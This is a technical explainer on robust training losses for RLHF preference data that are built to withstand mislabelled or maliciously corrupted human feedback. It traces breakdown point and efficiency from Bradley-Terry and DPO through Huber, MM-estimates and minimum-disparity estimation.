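# Breakdown Point and Efficiency in Robust Losses for Preference Data: Does Protection Against Corrupted Human Feedback Cost Accuracy on Clean Data?

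## What are breakdown point and efficiency, and how does feedback get corrupted?

A robust loss for preference data is a training loss meant to limit the harm that wrong labels do when a language model learns from human judgments. In each judgment, a person, or another model, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers train on large collections of these comparisons, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and some of the labels are wrong. Since the 1960s, statisticians have developed a theory of estimators that tolerate bad observations, and two of its measures are most relevant here. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate useless. Efficiency measures how well an estimator uses clean data. An estimator that scores well on one can score badly on the other, so a developer who adopts a robust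 loss would like to know whether it reduces accuracy when the labels are correct.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A preference record holds a prompt x, the answer a that the annotator marked as better, and the other answer b. A reward model is a network that gives every answer a score r(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: take a language model and add one linear layer on top that outputs a single number. Learning scores from choices requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which answer y₁ beats answer y₂ with probability

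exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. A difference of 0 makes the choice a coin toss, a difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the data can only ever reveal differences.

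Write m for the margin, r(x, a) − r(x, b). The usual training loss is the log loss,

L(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)),

averaged over all comparisons. Minimising it is maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry. Its slope is −σ(−m), so σ(−m) is the weight with which a comparison pulls on the model. Take a pair on which the model scores the marked answer 5 points higher. Its weight is about 0.007. Reverse the label and the margin becomes −5, with a weight of about 0.993, which is roughly 148 times as much. Under the log loss, then, the comparisons that most contradict the model move it most. That is what one wants while the labels are right.

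In the original procedure a second stage trains the language model itself (the "policy", π) to produce answers with high reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to a reference model π₀, normally the model as it was before this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best policy for the penalised objective has the form

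π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is a margin made of the policy's own probabilities:

m = β log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)].

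DPO puts this margin into the same log loss, so a robust replacement for L(m) can work for either a reward model or DPO. The weight σ(−m) also carries over to DPO. Developers can't simply delete it to protect against flipped labels, because when Rafailov and colleagues tried an update without it, the language model could degenerate.

### How a label comes to favour the worse answer

Some labels that favour the worse answer aren't errors. If two answers' true scores differ by 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 27 of 100 annotators will pick the weaker one, so data with that pattern count as clean. Similarly, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts as having a quantifiable weak preference, and accepts that training on it can be defensible. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to causes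 of disagreement other than chance, including ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and a real plurality of values. A model with one score per answer averages over groups that disagree for these reasons, perhaps unfairly, but their labels aren't errors either.

Random mislabelling is different: the annotator had a judgment, or would have had one with more care, and the record shows the opposite. Suppose every label flips with probability ε, whatever the comparison is about. If m₀ is the true difference in quality, the chance that the label favours the better answer goes from σ(m₀) to

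(1 − ε)σ(m₀) + ε(1 − σ(m₀)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m₀).

Noise in binary labels can only take the form of a flip, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes, whereas graded ratings can be wrong by degrees. Using a single flip rate for all comparisons is a simplification. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that the noise rate varies across comparisons because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. It also estimates the noise in two public human-labeled datasets at 3.58% for HelpSteer and 38.97% for HH-RLHF.

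The second figure is alarming, but it's hard to know how much of it is error. If every pair in a dataset had a true reward difference of 0.45, Bradley-Terry would assign 39% of the labels to the weaker answer even if no one made a mistake. Simulations can also make ordinary randomness look like corruption. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots on preferences with a "stochastic" noise model, in which a pair's label follows σ((r₁ − r₂)/τ). This is a Bradley-Terry model with all rewards divided by τ. A larger τ makes the labels noisier but doesn't change the underlying ranking, so such data are still clean by the definitions used here.

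Systematic error leans in one direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, and annotator drift, where labels change over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort the labels. Bukharin and colleagues simulated a short-sighted annotator who judges a robot's movement mainly by its last steps. There is evidence of such leanings in real feedback: in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency was directionally biased. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. (This shows that the choice of annotators matters a great deal. It doesn't show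 that every removed rating was wrong.)

Extra data helps much more against random flips than against systematic bias. If the flip rate is below one half, the majority of many labels on the same pair still favours the same answer as it would without flips. But if annotators overrate length, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the wrong preference.

Deliberate corruption is the hardest case, because someone chooses which labels to falsify. Bukharin and colleagues give the example of annotators for a content-moderation system who mark hate speech or misinformation as desirable. They model this by giving each comparison i its own disturbance δᵢ, so that the recorded preference has probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b) + δᵢ). Most δᵢ are zero, and the rest can take any value within a bound that their theory requires. They note that such corruption is generally harder to handle than flips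 drawn from a distribution.

### Ten readings, one of them wrong

The statistical definitions are easiest to see on plain numbers. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, returned to data from a 1905 experiment on two sleeping drugs, which many textbooks had copied as an example of normally distributed data. The ten differences between the drugs, in hours of extra sleep and from largest to smallest, are 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3 (twice), 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.

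The mean is 1.58 and the median is 1.30. Without the suspicious 4.6, the mean drops to 1.24 while the median stays at 1.30. If a clerk misplaced the decimal point and entered 46 instead of 4.6, the mean would jump to 5.72, and with 460 it would be 47.12. The median would be 1.30 in both cases.

The usual description of such data is the contamination model, which Hampel credits to Peter Huber:

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH.

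Here F₀ is the distribution the statistician assumes, H can be any distribution, and ε is the share of observations that come from H. Hampel collected reports on routine data and concluded that 5–10% wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". Random label flips fit the same formula, with H as the distribution of comparisons with reversed labels.

For a sample of n readings, Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define the breakdown point of an estimate T as

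(1/n) · min{k : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞},

where x is the original sample and the supremum runs over all samples x′ that replace at most k of its readings. In words: count how many readings an adversary must replace to push the estimate as far away as they like, and divide by n. For the mean one is enough, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which tends to 0 in large samples. The median of ten readings needs five. With four bad values the median still lies within the range of the good ones. With five it is the average of one good and one bad value, and the adversary can send it anywhere. The general formula is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, with limit 1/2, and no estimate that moves along when all the readings shift by the same amount can do better.

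Staying within the range of the good readings is a weak guarantee. Replacing the four lowest readings with enormous ones moves the median from 1.30 to 3.5, the midpoint of 2.4 and 4.6. The median hasn't broken down, but nobody would want to use it. The definition also assumes that observations and estimates can grow without bound, so breakdown has to be defined differently for labels that can take only two values.

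### The price of the median

If all ten readings had been good, the median would have been the worse choice. Take n independent readings from a normal distribution with variance s². The mean has variance s²/n, and no unbiased estimator can beat that. The median has variance of about (π/2)s²/n when n is large. Efficiency is the lowest achievable variance divided by the actual one:

efficiency = (s²/n) / ((π/2)s²/n) = 2/π ≈ 0.64.

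The mean therefore has an efficiency of 100% and the median about 64%. A statistician who uses the median needs about 1,571 readings, or π/2 times as many, to match the precision of the mean with 1,000. With equal sample sizes, the median's standard error is about 25% larger.

These figures hold only under the assumed model. Hampel cites a calculation by John Tukey in which one reading in ten comes from a normal distribution three times as wide, a mild form of error. The mean's efficiency then drops to about 70%, no better than the median's.

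Where does the median lose its 36%? The influence function gives the answer. It measures how an estimate responds when a tiny share t of the data moves to a single point z:

IF(z) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tδ_z) − T(F)] / t,

with δ_z as the distribution that puts everything on z. (This δ has nothing to do with the disturbances of Bukharin and colleagues.) The University of British Columbia's lecture notes *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* work it out for standard normal data. For the mean, IF(z) = z, which grows without bound. For the median it is √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 for any z above the centre and −1.25 for any z below. Add one reading of 100 to 99 ordinary ones, and the mean moves by about 1 while the median moves by about 0.0125. The median registers only the side on which a reading falls and ignores the distance. Ignoring distance protects it from the clerk's 460, and it also discards information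 that good readings contain.

The influence function also gives the efficiency. Under suitable conditions, an estimator's large-sample variance (times n) is the average of IF(z)² over the data. This average is 1 for the mean and π/2, or about 1.25², for the median. Classical statistics also has estimators that combine a high breakdown point with high efficiency.

Comparing variances only makes sense if both estimators target the same quantity. Hampel's condition for this is Fisher consistency, T(F_θ) = θ, which means the estimator returns the true parameter θ when applied to the entire distribution F_θ instead of a sample. The mean and the median are both Fisher consistent for the centre of normal data, because a normal distribution's mean and median are equal. The log loss is Fisher consistent for Bradley-Terry data. If the better answer wins with probability p, the expected loss at margin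 m is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m). Its derivative is σ(m) − p, so the minimum is where σ(m) = p, which is the true margin.

When some labels are flipped, the model no longer recovers the true margin. At a true margin of 3 and a flip rate of 10%, the label favours the better answer 86% of the time instead of 95%, and a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately learns a margin of 1.83. A true margin of 0.5 becomes 0.40. The large margin shrinks proportionally more than the small one, but both keep their sign.

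### Which efficiency matters for preference data

For preference data, "efficiency on clean data" can refer to at least three quantities.

The classical measure of efficiency compares the variance of the estimated parameters. This variance is well defined for a linear reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and the weights are the parameters. A loss with 64% efficiency, trained on 100,000 clean comparisons, estimates those weights about as precisely as the log loss does from 64,000. In a neural network, many settings of the weights produce the same scores, so the variance of individual weights is not very informative, and one would have to compare the variance of the margins instead.

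Most experiments report accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share of pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator preferred. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, the difference between the two scores. Doubling or halving every reward leaves it unchanged, and a noisier estimate changes it only by moving some margin across zero, which happens mostly on near-ties. Honest disagreement among annotators also limits accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the two answers in every pair differed in reward by 1, a perfect reward model would agree with only 73% of clean labels. A loss can therefore be quite inefficient in the classical sense and show almost no drop in accuracy.

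Developers ultimately care about the quality of the trained policy, which also depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and β = 1. A reward model with the correct margin of 3 leads to a policy that chooses the better answer 95% of the time, against 86% with the shrunken margin of 1.83, although both reward models rank the pair correctly. Large errors in the wrong direction are worse, because policy training favors answers with high scores, including some unlike anything in the comparison data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* warns that confident but incorrect rewards could severely misguide this training. A few such errors barely change measured accuracy. Conversely, a reward model that misorders many nearly equal answers has lower accuracy, but the resulting policy is only slightly worse.

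To say how much worse a robust loss does than the log loss, given clean Bradley-Terry labels and the same number of comparisons, we therefore have to specify whether we are measuring the variance of its estimates, its held-out accuracy, or the quality of the final policy.

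## In classical statistics, must a high breakdown point cost efficiency?

Replacing the mean with the median raises the breakdown point from zero to 50% but loses 36% of the efficiency. By 1964, statisticians had found a much better trade-off for estimating the centre of a sample. Finding one for regression, which predicts one quantity from several others and so is closer to training a reward model, took until the 1980s.

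### Huber's compromise between mean and median

Peter Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted in 1992) starts from the contamination model, with a normal distribution F₀ for the good readings and H for the bad ones. For any estimate T, some choices of H make the large-sample variance V(T, F) under the mixture F much worse than others. Huber looked for the T whose worst variance is smallest:

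min over T of max over H of V(T, F).

The solution minimises the sum of ρ((xᵢ − T)/s) over the readings, where s is an estimate of their spread and ρ is the function that statisticians now call the Huber loss:

ρ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ c, and c|u| − c²/2 if |u| > c.

Estimates that minimise a sum of losses in this way are called M-estimates. The slope of the loss, ψ(u), is how strongly a reading pulls on the estimate. Under the Huber loss, this pull grows with distance up to c, as it does for the mean, and stays constant beyond c, as it does for the median.

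An M-estimate's efficiency on normal data is [E ψ′(Z)]² / E[ψ(Z)²], where Z is standard normal. For c = 1.345, the numerator is 0.8214², because 82.14% of normal readings lie within 1.345 standard deviations of the centre, and the denominator is 0.7102. The ratio is 0.95, which is why 1.345 is the customary choice. For the ten sleeping-drug readings, the estimate with this loss is 1.37 hours (with s based on the median distance from the median), and it stays the same when the clerk enters 460 instead of 4.6.

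This estimate also has a breakdown point of 50%, as long as s does too. If T is far from the good readings, each of them pulls it back with force c, and each bad reading pulls it away with force at most c. The bad readings can therefore keep T far away only if they are at least as numerous as the good ones. So for the centre of a sample, an estimate can match the median's breakdown point while giving up 5% of efficiency.

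The constant 1.345 is also Huber's minimax choice for a contamination rate of about 5.8%. At that rate, the variance of Huber's estimator (times n, for a standard normal F₀) can reach 1.29, compared with 1.77 for the median and infinity for the mean. On clean data, the variances are 1.05 for Huber's estimator, 1.57 for the median and 1 for the mean.

### Breakdown is not the same as bias

These worst-case variances assume that H is symmetric, so readings are too high as often as they are too low. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, calls that assumption "repugnant" but says he made it because asymmetric errors shift an estimate by an amount that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, whereas random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With unlimited data, only the shift would matter, and the optimal estimate would be the median, which is relatively inefficient.

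The maximum bias B(ε) measures this shift as the furthest that a share ε of bad data can move an estimate from the truth when the sample is unlimited. The breakdown point is the share at which B(ε) becomes infinite, so two estimates with the same breakdown point can have very different maximum biases at smaller shares.

For the median, B(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), where Φ is the normal distribution function and B is measured in standard deviations. Bad readings can move the median by up to 0.14 if they make up 10% of the data and by up to 0.32 if they make up 20%. For the Huber loss with c = 1.345 and a known spread, the figures are 0.18 and 0.42.

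Huber proved in 1964 that no estimate that shifts along with the readings has a smaller maximum bias than the median, so gaining efficiency means accepting a larger maximum bias. Martin and Zamar (1991), in *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location*, calculated how much larger by minimising the maximum bias among M-estimates with a required efficiency. They consider the increase relatively small when efficiency rises from 64% to 90–95%, and a maximum bias 10% above the median's allows an efficiency of 85–90%. Whether the extra efficiency is worth the extra bias depends on the sample size. With 25 readings, the mean has a standard error of 0.20, so random error matters about as much as the bias. With 10,000, a size that preference datasets often reach or exceed, the standard error is 0.01, far smaller than a bias of 0.14 or 0.18.

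Maximum bias is often hard to calculate, so Hampel, who introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis, worked with the slope of the maximum bias at ε = 0. Under suitable conditions, this slope is the largest absolute value of the influence function. Hampel's problem is to find the estimate with the smallest variance on clean data among all those whose influence function stays within a bound b. Svarc (2006), in *Estimadores de regresión de tipo M combinando alta eficiencia y bajo máximo*, describes this as a linear approximation to the problem about bias. For the centre of normal data, the solution is again the Huber loss, with c chosen so that c/(2Φ(c) − 1) = b. The bound can't be lower than the median's 1.25, and c = 1.345 corresponds to a bound of 1.64. Multiplying 1.64 by a contamination of 10% gives an approximate bias of 0.164, slightly less than the exact 0.182.

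Martin and Zamar solved the exact problem and found a loss very close to Huber's, so the approximation works well in this case. Huber still objects to the approximation in general because limiting influence at the ideal model doesn't guarantee stability when a nonzero share of the data is bad. He recommends at least checking the breakdown point of any procedure built this way, which matters a great deal in regression.

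### Why regression is harder

In linear regression, observation i has predictors xᵢ and a response yᵢ = xᵢ′θ + uᵢ, where θ holds p coefficients and uᵢ is random error. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared residuals rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ′θ. The Huber loss limits ψ(r), but Svarc explains that an observation's influence is proportional to ψ(r) times its predictors. An observation with extreme predictors, called a leverage point, can therefore still have unlimited influence on the estimate of θ.

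Suppose y equals x plus a small error, and 100 good observations have x = 1 or x = −1. Add one bad observation with x = 1,000 and y = −5,000. Under the absolute loss |r|, the true slope of 1 leaves this point with a residual of 6,000. A slope of −5 fits it exactly and misses each good point by about 6, for a total loss of about 600. The fitted line therefore goes through the bad point. The Huber loss also fails here because it too grows without limit.

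The loss itself has to be bounded, and not just its slope. A popular choice is Tukey's biweight,

ρ(u) = 3u² − 3u⁴ + u⁶ if |u| ≤ 1, and 1 if |u| > 1,

with u = r/(ks) for some spread s and cutoff k. No observation can now cost more than 1. If a residual of 6 lies beyond the cutoff, ignoring the bad point costs 1 and following it costs about 100. The biweight is redescending: its slope returns to zero, so a distant observation exerts no pull at all.

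A bounded loss still needs a reliable estimate of spread and a sensible starting point, and for a long time no one knew how to get them from badly contaminated data. Generalised M-estimates, which give less weight to observations with outlying predictors, were the main alternative. Rousseeuw (1984) reports in *Least Median of Squares Regression* that their breakdown point is at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of coefficients. This limit is about 9% with ten coefficients and under 1% with a hundred. This raised the question of whether regression with a high breakdown point was possible.

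Rousseeuw notes that Siegel showed in 1982 that regression could reach a 50% breakdown point, using repeated medians. Least median of squares, which Hampel had proposed in 1975 and Rousseeuw developed further, minimises the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum. It also has a 50% breakdown point, but its error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times the data instead of four, and its efficiency tends to zero as the sample grows. In simulations with two coefficients and normal errors, Gervini and Yohai (2002), in *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators*, measured its efficiency at 20% with 20 observations and 8% with 1,000.

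Rousseeuw and Yohai's S-estimates, also from 1984, restored the usual 1/√n rate. Each candidate θ has a spread s, defined as the value at which the average of ρ(rᵢ/(ks)) equals a constant b. The S-estimate is the θ with the smallest spread. Its breakdown point is the smaller of b and 1 − b, so b = 0.5 gives 50%. With b = 0.5, the biweight needs k = 1.547 for s to match the standard deviation of clean normal errors. This cutoff discards the 12% of clean observations whose errors exceed 1.547 standard deviations, and an observation one standard deviation away keeps only 34% of its full weight.

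A biweight S-estimate of regression with a 50% breakdown point has an efficiency of 28.7%, according to Berrendero, Mendes and Tyler (2007), in *On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression*. Tuning it to 95% efficiency lowers its breakdown point to 12%. Other losses don't help much, because Hössjer (1992), in *On the optimality of S-estimators*, found that no S-estimate of regression with a 50% breakdown point can exceed 33% efficiency under normal errors.

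This efficiency ceiling applies only to one class of estimates in one kind of problem. Croux, Dehon and Yadine (2011) proved that S-estimates of the centre and scatter of data in two or more dimensions can have the maximum breakdown point and still come arbitrarily close to 100% efficiency.

### Yohai's three stages

In an S-estimate of regression, a single cutoff determines both how much contamination the estimate withstands and how much use it makes of good observations. Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, separated the two jobs. With the biweight and the constants that Berrendero and colleagues give, his MM-estimate works as follows:

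1. Compute a first fit θ₀ with a high breakdown point, such as an S-estimate. It doesn't need to be efficient.
2. Take the residuals of θ₀ and find the spread s at which the average of ρ(rᵢ/(1.56s)) is 0.5. Keep this s fixed from now on.
3. Starting from θ₀, adjust θ to reduce the average of ρ(rᵢ/(4.68s)) until it reaches a minimum.

The refit is efficient because its cutoff is wide. An observation one standard deviation away keeps 91% of full weight, and only about three normal errors in a million fall beyond 4.68 standard deviations. On clean data the refit has 95% efficiency, no matter how inefficient the S-estimate was.

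The refit keeps the 50% breakdown point because it can only reduce the average loss. At θ₀ the average loss with the narrow cutoff is 0.5. The wide cutoff assigns a smaller loss to the same residuals, so the refit starts below 0.5 and stays below it. A fit that had diverged towards infinity would miss nearly all the good observations by enormous distances, and each of those would have a loss of 1. If more than half of the observations are good, the average loss at such a fit would be above 0.5, so the refit can't end there.

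So one estimate has both a 50% breakdown point and 95% efficiency. Yohai and Zamar (1988), in *High breakdown-point estimates of regression*, combined the two properties differently, by minimising a more efficient measure of spread.

### Removing the last 5%

An older method takes a robust first fit, deletes every observation whose residual exceeds 2.5 times the estimated spread, and applies least squares to the rest. On clean normal data it always deletes about 1.2% of the observations, so its efficiency stays below 100% however large the sample is. To avoid this loss, Gervini and Yohai let the data determine the cutoff. They compare the distribution of the absolute residuals with the one that normal errors would produce, find the largest excess of residuals above any threshold of 2.5 or more, and delete only that share of the observations.

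Take 1,000 observations, 100 of which are gross outliers. A normal distribution would put about 12 residuals beyond 2.5, but the sample has about 111. The largest excess is close to 10%, so the procedure deletes roughly the 100 largest residuals. With clean data the excess shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and the estimate becomes ordinary least squares. It is therefore fully efficient in the limit, and it keeps the first fit's 50% breakdown point. (Some methods for preference data follow the same plan: they remove suspect labels and then train with the ordinary loss. Minimum-disparity estimation, which compares whole distributions, is another route by which Beran, in *Robust Location Estimates*, found efficiency and robustness compatible.)

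This estimate nevertheless has the same unbounded influence function as least squares. Generalised M-estimates, by contrast, have bounded influence but a breakdown point that tends to zero as p grows. Gervini and Yohai conclude that bounded influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. An estimate can thus have both a high breakdown point and full asymptotic efficiency, so there is no trade-off if estimates are judged by these two measures alone.

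### The remaining costs

A trade-off remains between efficiency and maximum bias. Berrendero and colleagues show that, under a condition that usually holds, an MM-estimate has a larger maximum bias than the S-estimate it starts from. With normal errors, predictors with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% contamination, their formulas give a maximum bias of about 0.88 for the S-estimate, which has 28.7% efficiency. The maximum bias is 1.02 for an MM-estimate with 85% efficiency and 1.24 for one with 95%, if the refit reaches the lowest minimum. All three have a breakdown point of 50%, but with a bias of 1.24, a coefficient whose true value is 1 could be estimated as −0.24. A 50% breakdown point therefore doesn't guarantee even the right sign when a tenth of the data is bad.

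Part of this efficiency loss comes from the choice of estimator. Berrendero and colleagues also studied constrained M-estimates, which turn the S-estimate's condition on the average loss into an upper limit and minimise a different objective. One of these has an efficiency of 61.1% and a maximum bias that never exceeds that of the 28.7% efficient S-estimate, so switching to it raises efficiency without increasing maximum bias. The conflict between low bias and efficiency is unavoidable only near the smallest achievable bias, where the median has 64% efficiency and its closest counterpart in regression, least median of squares, has zero efficiency in the limit.

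Improving efficiency can increase the maximum bias only slightly. When Gervini and Yohai applied their reweighting to least median of squares, the maximum bias rose from 0.83 to 0.85 at 10% contamination and from 1.52 to 1.56 at 20%. They calculated this only for bad observations that are all at one point, so other kinds of contamination might produce a larger bias.

The reweighted estimate also approaches full efficiency only in large samples. With five coefficients, normal errors and an S-estimate as the first fit, it was 50% efficient with 50 observations, 74% with 100 and 96% with 1,000. When the errors followed a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), it was 89% efficient with 1,000 observations, while least squares was only 51% efficient. The efficiency of least squares in small samples depends on the errors being normal.

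A bounded loss is also harder to minimize. It is not convex, so it can have many local minima, and Gervini and Yohai consider it impractical to find the lowest one unless p is very small. The usual workaround is to draw random subsets just large enough to determine a fit, fit each one exactly, and keep the best fit. At least one subset must contain no bad observations. If half of the data is bad, a 99% chance of drawing such a subset takes about 145 draws with five coefficients and almost five million with 20. For a linear reward model with 1,000 features, the method is infeasible even at 10% contamination, because the chance that a given subset is clean is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵.

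### How much breakdown is worth having?

Huber came to doubt that one should maximise the breakdown point. His best example is an experiment with p predictors and the same number of observations at each of p + 1 distinct settings. If half of the observations at one setting are bad, no method can recover the true value there. The highest possible breakdown point is therefore about 1/(2(p + 1)), or 5% with nine predictors, and taking the median at each setting achieves it. Shifting all the settings by tiny random amounts raises the breakdown point of least median of squares and S-estimates to nearly 50%, although the data contain practically the same information.

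Huber explains that these estimates now extrapolate. At each setting, they give more weight to a value projected from distant observations at the other settings than to the observations made there. This loses efficiency and makes the fit sensitive to small errors that affect most observations, such as rounding. He concludes that regression with a high breakdown point isn't necessarily robust. He also argues that when a large sample is heavily contaminated, it may be more useful to study and model the bad part than to apply a high-breakdown method blindly. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002), he calls uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% just as foolish as uncritical use of procedures with a breakdown point below 5%.

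He (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, concedes that there is usually no good reason to aim for the highest possible breakdown point. He sees some truth in the charge that high-breakdown estimates are unstable under small changes, but thinks it is about as true as the claim that efficient estimates usually have low breakdown points. In his view, statisticians have to balance breakdown against other qualities. He adds that better algorithms and faster computers have made more high-breakdown methods practical.

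Huber reports Tukey's view that all efficiencies between 90% and 100% are nearly the same to someone who uses a robust method. If so, there is little reason to accept a noticeably larger bias to gain the last few per cent of efficiency.

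## How does minimum-disparity estimation combine full efficiency with robustness?

Minimum-disparity estimation compares the frequencies in the data with the probabilities under a model, so statisticians can use it for much more than estimating centres and regression lines. It looks like a better fit for preference data than MM-estimates and their relatives, which work on residuals, the distances between observed and fitted values. A preference label has no such distance because it only records which of two answers was chosen, and each answer has some probability under the model. When the model is correct, minimum-disparity estimates are as precise in large samples as maximum likelihood estimates, and under suitable conditions they have a breakdown point of 50%.

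Beran (1977), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, introduced the best-known form of minimum-disparity estimation. It chooses the parameter whose distribution is closest to the data in Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Lindsay (1994), in *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, extended the method to a wide class of distances and explained why it can be both efficient and robust.

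### Frequencies against probabilities

Suppose every observation falls into one of several cells, for example the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let d(x) be the share of the observations in cell x, and f(x) the probability of that cell under the model with parameter θ. The Pearson residual is

δ(x) = d(x)/f(x) − 1.

It is 0 when the share equals the probability and −1 when the cell is empty, and it has no upper limit. (It is unrelated to the disturbances δᵢ of Bukharin and colleagues.) A disparity is a weighted sum of a convex function G of these residuals,

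Σ f(x) G(δ(x)),

and the estimate is the θ that minimises it. González, Minuesa and del Puerto (2015), in *Minimum disparity estimation in controlled branching processes*, give the equation that θ must satisfy at the minimum:

Σ A(δ(x)) ∇f(x) = 0, where A(δ) = (1 + δ)G′(δ) − G(δ).

Here ∇f(x) is the rate at which the cell's probability changes with θ, and A is the residual adjustment function. Rescaling A so that A(0) = 0 and A′(0) = 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, so choosing a disparity then means choosing the shape of A. Maximum likelihood corresponds to A(δ) = δ.

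| Disparity | A(δ) | Empty cell (δ = −1) | δ = 0.03 | δ = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | δ | −1 | 0.0300 | 99 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 2[√(1 + δ) − 1] | −2 | 0.0298 | 18 |
| Negative exponential | 2 − (2 + δ)exp(−δ) | −0.72 | 0.0300 | 2 |

The column for 0.03 explains the efficiency. Take a cell with probability 0.1 and 10,000 clean observations. The cell will hold about 1,000 of them, give or take 30, so a typical residual is 0.03, and at that size the three functions nearly coincide. In general,

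A(δ) = δ + A₂δ²/2 + …,

where A₂ is the second derivative of A at zero. The first term reproduces the likelihood equation. On clean data δ shrinks like 1/√n, so the remaining terms shrink like 1/n and become negligible next to the sampling error. Every disparity with A(0) = 0 and A′(0) = 1 therefore has the same large-sample variance as maximum likelihood. Statisticians call this first-order efficiency. The curvature A₂ affects only the finer, second-order loss of information, which is zero when A₂ = 0.

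The last column explains the robustness. Suppose the model gives a cell a probability of 0.001, but 10% of the data fall in it. The residual is 0.1/0.001 − 1 = 99. The likelihood uses the full 99, the Hellinger distance reduces it to 18, and the negative exponential disparity reduces it to 2.

The cell's pull on θ also depends on its probability, because ∇f(x) equals f(x) times the gradient of log f(x). Multiplying A(δ) by f(x) gives 0.099 for the likelihood and 0.018 for the Hellinger distance. If the same 10% of the data sat in a cell with a probability of one in a million, the products would be 0.1 and 0.0006. The gradient of log f(x) grows as a cell becomes less probable, but for a normal mean it grows far too slowly to offset the drop in the Hellinger product. So under the Hellinger distance, a cluster of bad observations loses its pull as it moves away from the rest. According to *Minimum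 Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models* (Basu and Lindsay, 1994), if A grows no faster than √δ, the estimate approaches the value it would have without the bad data as a fixed share of them moves off to infinity.

Lindsay derived a 50% breakdown point from this behaviour of A at large δ. *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews the guarantees for estimating the centre and scatter of multivariate data. Tamura and Boos showed in 1986 that the minimum Hellinger estimate has a breakdown point of at least 1/4, and Toma later raised this bound to 1/2. Neither bound falls as the number of dimensions p grows, whereas the breakdown point of the corresponding M-estimates can't exceed 1/(p + 1).

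The Hellinger distance counts an empty cell as −2, twice as much as the likelihood does, which can make the estimate unstable when a small sample leaves many cells empty. The negative exponential disparity reduces the effect of both crowded and empty cells, and it is also second-order efficient because its A₂ is zero.

### One influence function, very different robustness

All these estimates have the same influence function at the model as maximum likelihood, so by that measure the minimum Hellinger estimate of a normal centre is as fragile as the mean.

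The influence function is misleading here because it is calculated by letting the share t of the data moved to a point z go to zero while z stays fixed. The residual at z is roughly t/f(z), which also goes to zero, so only A′(0) = 1 matters. With real outliers, the share is fixed and f(z) is tiny, so the residual is large. Beran noted in 1977 that a robust measure of location need not have a bounded influence function.

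Basu and Lindsay improved the approximation by adding the next term, which is proportional to A₂. With 1% of the data at three standard deviations, the influence function predicts a bias of 0.030. For the Hellinger distance, A₂ is −1/2, and their formula with moderate smoothing lowers the predicted bias to 0.025. The correction grows quickly with the outlier's distance.

Smoothing is necessary because continuous readings almost never coincide, so no cell holds a meaningful share of them. The usual method is a kernel density estimate, which spreads each reading over a small neighbourhood. Basu and Lindsay smooth the model with the same kernel, so it still matches clean data at any kernel width. With a normal model and a normal kernel, this loses no information.

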